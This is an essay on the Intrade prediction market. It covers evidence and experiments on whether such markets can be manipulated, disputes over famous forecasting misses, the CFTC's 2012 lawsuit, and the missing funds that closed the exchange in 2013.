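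The full-deposit rule made things worse by favouring whoever backed the underdog. Each Romney contract that Trader B bought at 30 cost him $3, while the seller had to put up $7. At 7:30 p.m. on election day, buying all the Obama contracts he was offering would have taken over $100,000 in cash already deposited with Intrade in Dublin.

Wiblin admitted, though, that slow transfers can't explain the whole gap, because it had been visible for three weeks, long enough to wire money. A commenter replying on Sethi's post, apparently Sethi himself, saw no sign of manipulation until the day before the election and blamed the earlier gap on the ordinary costs of arbitrage. Traders had to deposit money on two exchanges, one of them in pounds, and a gap of less than about three points would not cover the fees.

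A trader could buy Obama on Intrade without an offsetting bet on Betfair, but then he risked losing his stake. If he thought Obama had an 82 percent chance and could buy at 70, he would stake only 40 percent of his wealth under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula. McCluskey's objection from 2004 applies here. Free entry is not enough to correct a price if the people who enter bet cautiously and a partisan is willing to lose $7 million.

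A 2010 post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour quotes the standard reply that a manipulator "can't buy the price signal, he just rents it". The blogger agreed, but added from his experience trading on another exchange that deposit limits can keep prices wrong for a very long time. Trader B sustained his effect on the price for months.

### Planned trades

Suspected cases of manipulation are weak evidence because nobody knows what the price would have been otherwise. Rhode and Strumpf avoided this problem by making uninformed trades themselves. In 2000 one of them placed 11 sets of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange that capped each trader at $500. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The price rose by about 4 percent on average in the first half hour. Half of that rise disappeared within two hours and all of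 it within twelve. When he traded in two linked markets at once, as someone with inside news might, the effect lasted about a day.

Rhode and Strumpf also searched New York newspapers from 1880 to 1944, when brokers and party men bet openly on elections, and found 19 accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, an accusation against the Democrats coincided with a jump of about 12 points in the Democrat's price, most of which disappeared by the second day. The effects lasted longer in races for governor and mayor. They concluded that manipulating such markets for more than a short time is difficult and expensive.

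Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment with less reassuring results. They bet at random in 817 markets on Manifold, whose users could at the time give their winnings to charity but not keep them. They pushed some prices up five points, pushed others down five, and left the rest alone. This created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered groups, which was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty. A smaller follow-up in markets that paid out in dollars gave broadly similar results.

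Prices recovered more in busier markets. Within a week, they moved 33 percent of the way back in markets with more traders than the median, and 17 percent in the others. Where Metaculus, another forecasting site, carried the same question, they moved 47 percent of the way back. This suggests that Intrade's presidential contracts, which had thousands of traders and could be compared with Betfair's prices, would have recovered more than the small conditional contracts Hanson cared most about, which had neither advantage.

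The size of the price move probably explains much of the difference from 2004. When a price falls from 54 to 10 on no news, it is obviously wrong, so people rush to buy. When someone pushes it five points, other traders think he might know something, and they partly believe the new price. Trader B also kept his prices within a plausible range. McCluskey had been right that we can learn little about patient attacks from a clumsy one.

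### New Hampshire

Critics complained more often that Intrade had been wrong than that it had been manipulated. On 8 January 2008 Clinton won the Democratic primary in New Hampshire after traders had put her chances at 7 or 8 percent. Salmon recorded in *Trading Obama and Clinton, Redux* that Obama's contract for the nomination fell from above 75 to below 40 within hours. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that prediction markets "know no more than the conventional wisdom". Daniel Gross of Slate said that prices followed polls rather than led them.

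Hanson quoted both attacks in *Once More, With Feeling*, on Overcoming Bias, along with Wolfers's remark that long shots sometimes win. He complained that the media treat markets as oracles when the favourite wins and as charlatans when it loses. He argued that well-traded markets are rarely much less accurate than other lasting sources of forecasts, and are sometimes much more accurate. Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, put it more harshly on Econlib in 2008, calling it "demagoguery" to dismiss markets over a few famous misses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *In Defense Of Political Predictions*, told readers of The New Republic that events with an 8 percent chance should happen 8 percent of the time.

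These replies address the charge that the price was wrong, but Krugman's charge was that it added nothing. Abramowicz, another supporter of the markets, partly agreed with him. In *Prediction Markets vs. Conventional Wisdom* (2008), he conceded that when most of the information is public, prices reflect what well-informed people already believe. He valued the markets mainly for their objectivity, and expected more from subsidised markets on questions nobody had researched.

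Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different answer in *Buy Now Or Forever Hold Your Peace* on 4 February 2008, the day before the Super Tuesday primaries. He wrote that anyone who could really out-reason the market could make free money by trading, and that anyone who didn't trade didn't believe his own claim. Readers on Overcoming Bias replied that American card companies refused payments to Intrade and that a wire would arrive too late. One described a friend who had spent about five hours on arbitrage in 2004 and made $250. But a professional poker player who thought Intrade was easy to beat had put in $10,000, and he reported being up 35 percent after Super Tuesday.

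The challenge works as a reply to people who say that a price is too high, but not to Krugman, because someone who thinks the price merely repeats the polls has no reason to bet either way. One reader made this point by asking what he should do if he thought that both he and the market were bad at forecasting.

### The health-care ruling

On 28 June 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in Obama's health-care law that people buy insurance. Intrade traders had put the chance that the Court would strike it down at about 75 percent. The price had been 35 before the oral arguments in March and above 60 two days after they began. Strumpf had told a reporter that the price was "probably the best forecast" available, according to East Idaho News' *Betting Markets Predict Supreme Court Will Strike Down Individual Mandate*.

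This time the advocates disagreed. David Leonhardt of The New York Times suggested combining markets with experts, including those people follow on Twitter. He quoted Wolfers as saying that some markets, such as those on decisions made by a few people behind closed doors, are "basically pointless". Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in a post titled *Leonhardt Blows It*. He accepted that traders were unlikely to have inside information from the court, but argued that Twitter users didn't have it either. He wrote that a 75 percent price should be wrong a quarter of the time, and that studies had found such markets well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 75 percent happen about 75 percent of the time.

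Both men have a point. Wolfers was asking whether the price was very informative, and Hanson whether anything else would have been more informative. A comment quoted on Econlib in 2008 had already explained how a forecast can be calibrated but useless. If it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

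### What one miss can show

If prices are well calibrated and ten independent races each have a favourite at 93, there is a 52 percent chance that at least one favourite will lose. A single upset is still some evidence against good calibration. If candidates priced at 7 really won 25 percent of the time, Clinton's victory would have been about 3.6 times as likely as under good calibration. Someone who had thought good calibration ten times as likely as this alternative should now think it about 2.8 times as likely.

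But this calculation is fair only if the race was chosen before the result was known, and critics chose New Hampshire because the favourite lost. Ritholtz (2012), in *Individual Mandate to be ruled unconstitutional by the US Supreme Court*, also chose cases by their outcome. He listed Intrade's failures over the years and blamed them on traders being unlike the people who made the decisions. He may be right, but showing this would require comparing the failures with Intrade's successes.

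A proper test needs every contract of a given kind, priced at a time fixed in advance. If 100 independent favourites are priced at 75, about 25 should lose, with a standard deviation of about four, so 40 losses would be strong evidence against the market. Fifty state contracts in one election aren't fifty independent tests, because a single polling error can affect many of them. Rhode and Strumpf's New York records cover 52 elections. Candidates priced above 70 almost always won, so the odds understated their chances, which is the opposite of the error critics complained about.

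Advocates who say "it was only a probability" are right about any one miss, but if they say it about every miss and still count every hit as a success, no result can count against the market. Midas Oracle's *The GOP SC and Dem NV Showdown* complained that the warning about odds came out only after a debacle, and proposed attaching it before each election. Advocates can also blame suspected manipulation. One of Hanson's readers offered a third explanation, that the 75 percent price had been right until Chief Justice Roberts changed his mind at the last minute, and he took the price itself as evidence of the change.

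Hanson's general claim is hard to test because he didn't define a "well-traded" market or say how often "rarely" meant. His claim about Twitter could be tested more easily by asking readers for their estimates before each ruling, recording the Intrade price at the same time, and comparing the errors over a few dozen cases. Hanson was confident of the result but cited no such test.

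## The lawsuit, the collapse and the advocates' reactions

### What advocates asked of regulators

While defending Intrade's prices, the advocates also asked the American government to legalize such markets. In 2007, 25 economists, four of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement asking it to exempt small-stakes prediction markets from the gambling laws, according to Reason's *The Death of Intrade* (2013). The economist Kenneth Arrow and 21 co-authors argued for the markets again in *Science* in 2008. Steven Levitt, the economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, didn't sign the 2007 statement because he thought it too timid. He saw no difference between a prediction market and a gambling market, and no reason for the government to interfere with either.

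In a letter dated 4 July 2008, Intrade's CEO, John Delaney, complained that many academics wanted a "safe harbor" for academic sites only. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and options in the United States, had asked for comments on how to treat prediction markets. Midas Oracle's *How InTrade CEO John Delaney rightfully spanked the posteriors of Bobs little…* reprints the letter. Delaney wrote that Intrade had supplied most of these academics with data, typically free, and had listed contracts that Hanson, Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested. He guessed that they were asking for what they thought they could get, and he wanted the same rules for everyone. His footnotes quoted Hanson and Wolfers praising Intrade. He had a lot at stake, since 78 percent of the site's traffic that year came from the United States.

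Three days later, Hanson sent the CFTC his own comment, which Midas Oracle's *How InTrade CEO John Delaney tried to undo the great damage done…* also reprints. He had heard that approval for a futures market cost around $1 million. He wrote that this might suit markets where companies hedge large risks, but that a market for collecting information can be tiny, because a few tens of dollars are enough to motivate people in laboratory experiments. He argued that answers to a million questions, each worth $1,000 to society, would be worth $1 billion in total, but that nobody would set up markets on them unless approval cost less than a few hundred dollars per market.

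Hanson didn't share the academics' preference for non-profit exchanges, and called it "mostly wishful thinking" to expect them to behave better. He proposed that the CFTC permit, at the least, any market whose sponsor ensured that traders did not lose money on average. A sponsor who pays for that presumably wants the information the market produces. Intrade charged its traders, so it would have failed this test. Hanson thought the case for banning such exchanges was weak, and he told Midas Oracle that if he were king he would legalise gambling in general. But he understood the CFTC to be asking how to allow useful markets without indirectly allowing gambling. He did not discuss who would hold the traders' deposits.

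The advocates tried again on 3 February 2012, when 19 researchers, including Hanson, Wolfers, Zitzewitz, Rothschild and Arrow, wrote to the CFTC's chairman. Nadex, a regulated exchange in Chicago, wanted to list contracts on elections, and they supported it for four reasons:

- Political contracts at Iowa and Intrade had already made a lot of research possible.
- Companies are exposed to political risk, so a public price for that risk helps investors who trade shares and bonds.
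- University markets were too small, and offshore ones too hampered by the law, to show what the idea could do. Popular contracts on presidents would bring in traders who might then try less popular ones.
- Fears about gambling and manipulation were misplaced, because an election is an economically important event and not a game.

The signatories wrote that attempts to manipulate prices had only short-lived effects and often backfired when the press reported them. In a footnote, they added that manipulators seemed to attract opposing traders, as Hanson and Oprea had predicted. This is a weaker claim than Hanson's own, since opposing traders can turn up without making the price more accurate. Nine months later, the Romney trader kept Intrade's price out of line for much longer than a reader of the letter would have expected. However, the signatories had proposed an exchange that Americans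 could reach easily, which traders betting against Romney lacked. According to a postscript, none of the signatories except Hanson had investments in Nadex or paid consulting work with it.

The CFTC turned Nadex down in April, ruling that the contracts "involve gaming and are contrary to the public interest".

### The charges against Intrade

On 26 November 2012, twenty days after the presidential election, the CFTC sued Intrade and its parent company, Trade Exchange Network. The CFTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012) has three counts:

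1. From September 2007 to June 2012 the companies let Americans trade options outside a registered exchange. The CFTC counted Intrade's yes-or-no contracts on gold, oil, currencies, unemployment and acts of war as options.
2. The parent company broke a 2005 settlement, in which it had agreed to stop offering Americans such contracts and to tell them, in a pop-up notice, which ones they could not trade.
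3. Intrade certified for 2008 and 2009 that only "eligible contract participants" used its site. For an individual, this means having over $10 million, or over $5 million if he is hedging a risk. Intrade never asked its American users what they were worth.

In its complaint, the CFTC didn't accuse the companies of defrauding customers, manipulating prices or misusing deposits. None of the complaint's examples was an election contract, although elections had made Intrade famous. The CFTC (2012) gave a broader justification in its press release, where its head of enforcement said that the rule lets the agency "police market activity and protect market integrity".

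Intrade told its American customers to close their positions by 23 December and withdraw their money by the end of the year. Nadex (2012), the exchange that the researchers had supported in February, commended the CFTC for its "aggressive action".

### Caplan's defence

Bryan Caplan called Intrade his primary source of news. In a post on Econlib (2012), he said the charges were "probably true" but ridiculed the phrase about market integrity. He cited George Akerlof's theory of the market for lemons, in which buyers hold back when they can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Caplan argued that if Intrade's customers had needed a regulator's protection, they would have been afraid to send it money. They sent it eagerly, so he concluded that the company "exemplifies market integrity". He wrote that Intrade's reputation reassured them, as reputations do on eBay, and that this was all the protection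 any consumer needs.

Some of his readers were not convinced. Jason Ruspini, who had suggested contracts on tax rates to Intrade, thought this "tone-deaf" argument made legal markets less likely, because most people who had watched weeks of apparent manipulation would want some regulation. One customer complained that Intrade had changed the terms of a contract while he held it, and another time had kept some of his money when he tried to withdraw it. Another customer said he had never had a problem with Intrade, but his brother's money had disappeared at MF Global, a broker that the CFTC did regulate.

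Other advocates disliked the lawsuit but did not share Caplan's confidence. Wolfers discussed the definition of betting on National Public Radio, and GBH's *A Bet or a Prediction?* (2012) quotes him as saying, "Conceptually, to an economist, there's not a difference between betting and trading". The only difference he saw was that one word sounds more polite.

In their HuffPost article *Government Goes After Prediction Markets and Research*, Rothschild and the computer scientist David Pennock called the suit a loss for researchers and saw no evidence that Intrade had left its users worse off. But Rothschild also reported that traders worried about getting their money back. He and Pennock had argued in a paper that October that this worry was a major reason nobody closed the gap between Intrade's prices and Betfair's in 2008 and 2012.

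Even a small worry about getting paid can keep traders from correcting a price. Suppose a trader gives Obama a 75 percent chance and can buy Obama's contract for $7. The contract is worth $7.50 to him if Intrade is certain to pay. If he thinks there is a 7 percent chance that he will never get his money, it is worth 0.93 × $7.50, or just under $7, so he has no reason to buy it and push the price up. If Rothschild and Pennock are right, Caplan's premise was partly false, because customers did hold back and this made prices less accurate.

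Sethi thought the CFTC should spend its energy on real threats to financial stability. He could think of two objections to Intrade. The first was that its full-deposit rule tied up money that could have financed investment, but banks tied up vastly more in swaps and other derivatives. The second, which seemed more relevant to him, was that the deposits might not be safe. Intrade said it kept them separate from its own money, but no regulator checked, and licensing would have reduced the risk. His worry at the time was that an Irish bank might fail.

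### The closure and the missing money

Intrade stopped trading on 10 March 2013. In a notice on its site, the company blamed newly discovered circumstances that "may include financial irregularities". It closed every open contract at that day's market value and froze all balances, so even customers who held only cash could not withdraw it.

The company's auditors had signed a report on 4 February saying that they had "insufficient documentation" for payments to Delaney, a former director who had died near the summit of Everest in May 2011, and to others. The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million* reports that Intrade had paid him €1.07 million, and that its parent had paid him €612,283 and paid an unnamed third party €265,483. These payments total about $2.5 million, and some accounts attribute a similar sum, $2.6 million, to Delaney alone. Nobody has shown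 that he stole the money. Ron Bernstein, the co-founder who had returned as a director in November 2012, said only that there were no proper records of what the payments were for.

In April Bernstein announced that the companies were $700,000 short. He asked customers to accept half their money immediately and a "solemn promise" about the rest, and warned that the business would otherwise go into liquidation. Enough of them agreed. *Updates from Intrade* (Blackman, 2013) reproduces a November press release in which the company announced that by the 18th it would restore all the money these customers had left with it. If it did, they lost only the use of their money, for up to eight months.

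The lawsuit went on for years after the exchange had closed. In July 2015 a federal judge ruled for the CFTC on the first two counts. Powell (2015) reports that he also held the companies in contempt for failing to hand over evidence. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018), the companies had let Americans trade 5,503 prohibited contracts and had removed some of the blocks meant to keep them out. The CFTC dropped the count about false certifications. The companies gave up almost $250,000, which went to American customers, and in 2018 the judge added a $3 million penalty. The penalty was probably symbolic, because both companies had already called creditors' meetings to wind themselves up (O'Halloran, *Online betting business Intrade set to be wound up next week*).

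### Accurate prices and safe deposits

The dates refute Caplan's argument. The payments appear in the accounts for 2011, so when he praised Intrade's integrity in November 2012, the money had been gone for at least eleven months and the company's reputation had not suffered. People who knew Intrade far better had noticed nothing either. Snowberg and colleagues dedicated their June 2012 chapter to Delaney's memory, calling him an "innovator and source of inspiration".

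Reputation depends on what customers can see. Intrade's customers could see whether it settled a contract correctly and whether a withdrawal arrived, but not what was in its bank accounts. An exchange with money missing can keep paying withdrawals as long as customers don't all ask for their money at once. Sethi (2013), in *A Prediction Market Mystery*, compared the closure notice with Intrade's published promise to keep customers' funds in separate accounts. He wrote that the promise was sound but nothing existed to make the company keep it, and concluded that "reputational effects alone are simply not enough".

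The missing money is not evidence of whether Intrade's forecasts were good. Buyer and seller together deposited the full $10 for each contract, so no election result could bankrupt Intrade. Prices came from the traders' opinions, while the safety of the deposits depended on the company's bookkeeping, so an exchange can forecast well and keep its accounts badly. Bernstein made this point in his own defence, saying that the trouble had "absolutely nothing" to do with prediction markets. Bad bookkeeping could affect prices only by making traders fear that they would not be paid.

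### Regulators, managers or customers

Advocates and journalists disagreed about why Intrade collapsed. The libertarian magazine *Reason* blamed "overzealous regulators". Intrade's traders made over a million transactions in 2012, but by March 2013 they had made only about 50,000 that year. Bernstein said the company lost 75 percent of its remaining accounts when it shut out Americans. Gandel (2013), in *Why Intrade failed*, thought the damage had started long before the lawsuit, because doubts about the site's legality had always kept some users away.

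Hanson gave Reason a historical version of this argument. "Everything was illegal gambling to start with", he said, citing insurance, stocks, commodity futures and options. He argued that people banned these things when they saw no point in them, and later made exceptions as they came to see one. Markets had always collected information as a side effect of hedging or entertainment, but the public had not yet accepted information as a reason for having a market. He was hopeful because stocks and life insurance had also taken a long time to win acceptance.

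The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks betting on events is obviously disreputable, but Caplan chose his examples from products that gained acceptance. Congress banned futures on onions in the 1950s and on film takings in 2010, and Reason still listed both bans in 2013. Life insurance became respectable under regulation, so it is a much better precedent for Delaney's position than for Caplan's. In 2005 and again in 2008, Delaney had invited the CFTC to oversee Intrade.

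Others thought the missing money had vindicated the regulators. It did vindicate the general case for supervising people who hold deposits, but it is harder to credit the CFTC. Its staff had been looking into Intrade since December 2011, and its complaint did not mention the deposits. The agency had also received two invitations to inspect the books. MF Global shows that CFTC supervision did not guarantee the safety of customers' money anyway. Still, Intrade's management bears more blame than Reason's account suggests. If the company had kept its gold and oil contracts away from Americans, as it had agreed to do in 2005, the CFTC would have had much less to sue over. The shortfall would have existed even without a lawsuit. The lawsuit took away most of Intrade's business, and the missing money then forced it to close.

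The journalist Graeme Wood suggested in Pacific Standard's *Death at the Summit* that most people may not want accurate forecasts. On this view, they express political opinions to show which group they belong to, and would rather listen to a pundit on their own side than to one who is usually right. If so, hardly anyone wanted what Delaney was selling. Hanson made a similar point to Wood. He was satisfied that the markets predict well, but contrasted this with "the idea that people never really wanted more accurate sources".

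Wood applied this to futarchy, Hanson's proposed form of government, which would use prediction markets to choose policies. Hanson replied in *Graeme Wood on Futarchy*, on Overcoming Bias, that he didn't "much disagree". His remaining hope was to shame people into supporting the accuracy they claim to value, and he expected this to work first inside companies. He compared prediction markets with cost accounting. If no other firm tracked its costs, a manager who proposed doing so would seem to be hinting that somebody was stealing, but now that every firm does it, a manager who proposed stopping would be suspected of stealing.

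A manager who asks for a prediction market on whether a project will meet its deadline now seems to be admitting that his staff don't tell him the truth. If most firms ran such markets, refusing one would look like hiding a delay. Hanson thought governments would be much easier to persuade once these markets were normal in business.

This explains well why a useful practice might not spread, but not how it would start, since the first managers to try it have to put up with looking bad. To get it started, Hanson suggested markets on whether large companies would do better to keep or replace their chief executives, run in a country that allowed them. According to notes that Open Philanthropy (2014) published, he expected the business press to cover these markets, because the decision is public and its consequences show up fairly soon. His argument about manipulators applies here too, since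 an executive who bought contracts to flatter himself would only attract people to bet against him.

If the law was the obstacle, rather than a lack of interest from customers, forecasting should have flourished wherever the law didn't apply. Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017) pointed out that sites such as Metaculus involved no betting and no regulator, and that experiments had shown crowd forecasts worked, yet institutions took surprisingly little interest. Hanson attributed this to signalling and prestige, which is close to Wood's explanation. The comparison is imperfect because sites without betting also lack the money that makes many people want to trade.

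Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, come closer to a real test. Snowberg told Wood in 2013 that the fashion for prediction markets was over. He was wrong about the trading, which suggests that the law had been holding back many people who wanted to bet. But Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* finds that about 90 percent of Kalshi's volume is sports betting, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80 percent of Polymarket's. These figures fit Wood's view that people want the bets more than the forecasts. They don't settle the question, because many people may still consult the prices in markets with little trading.
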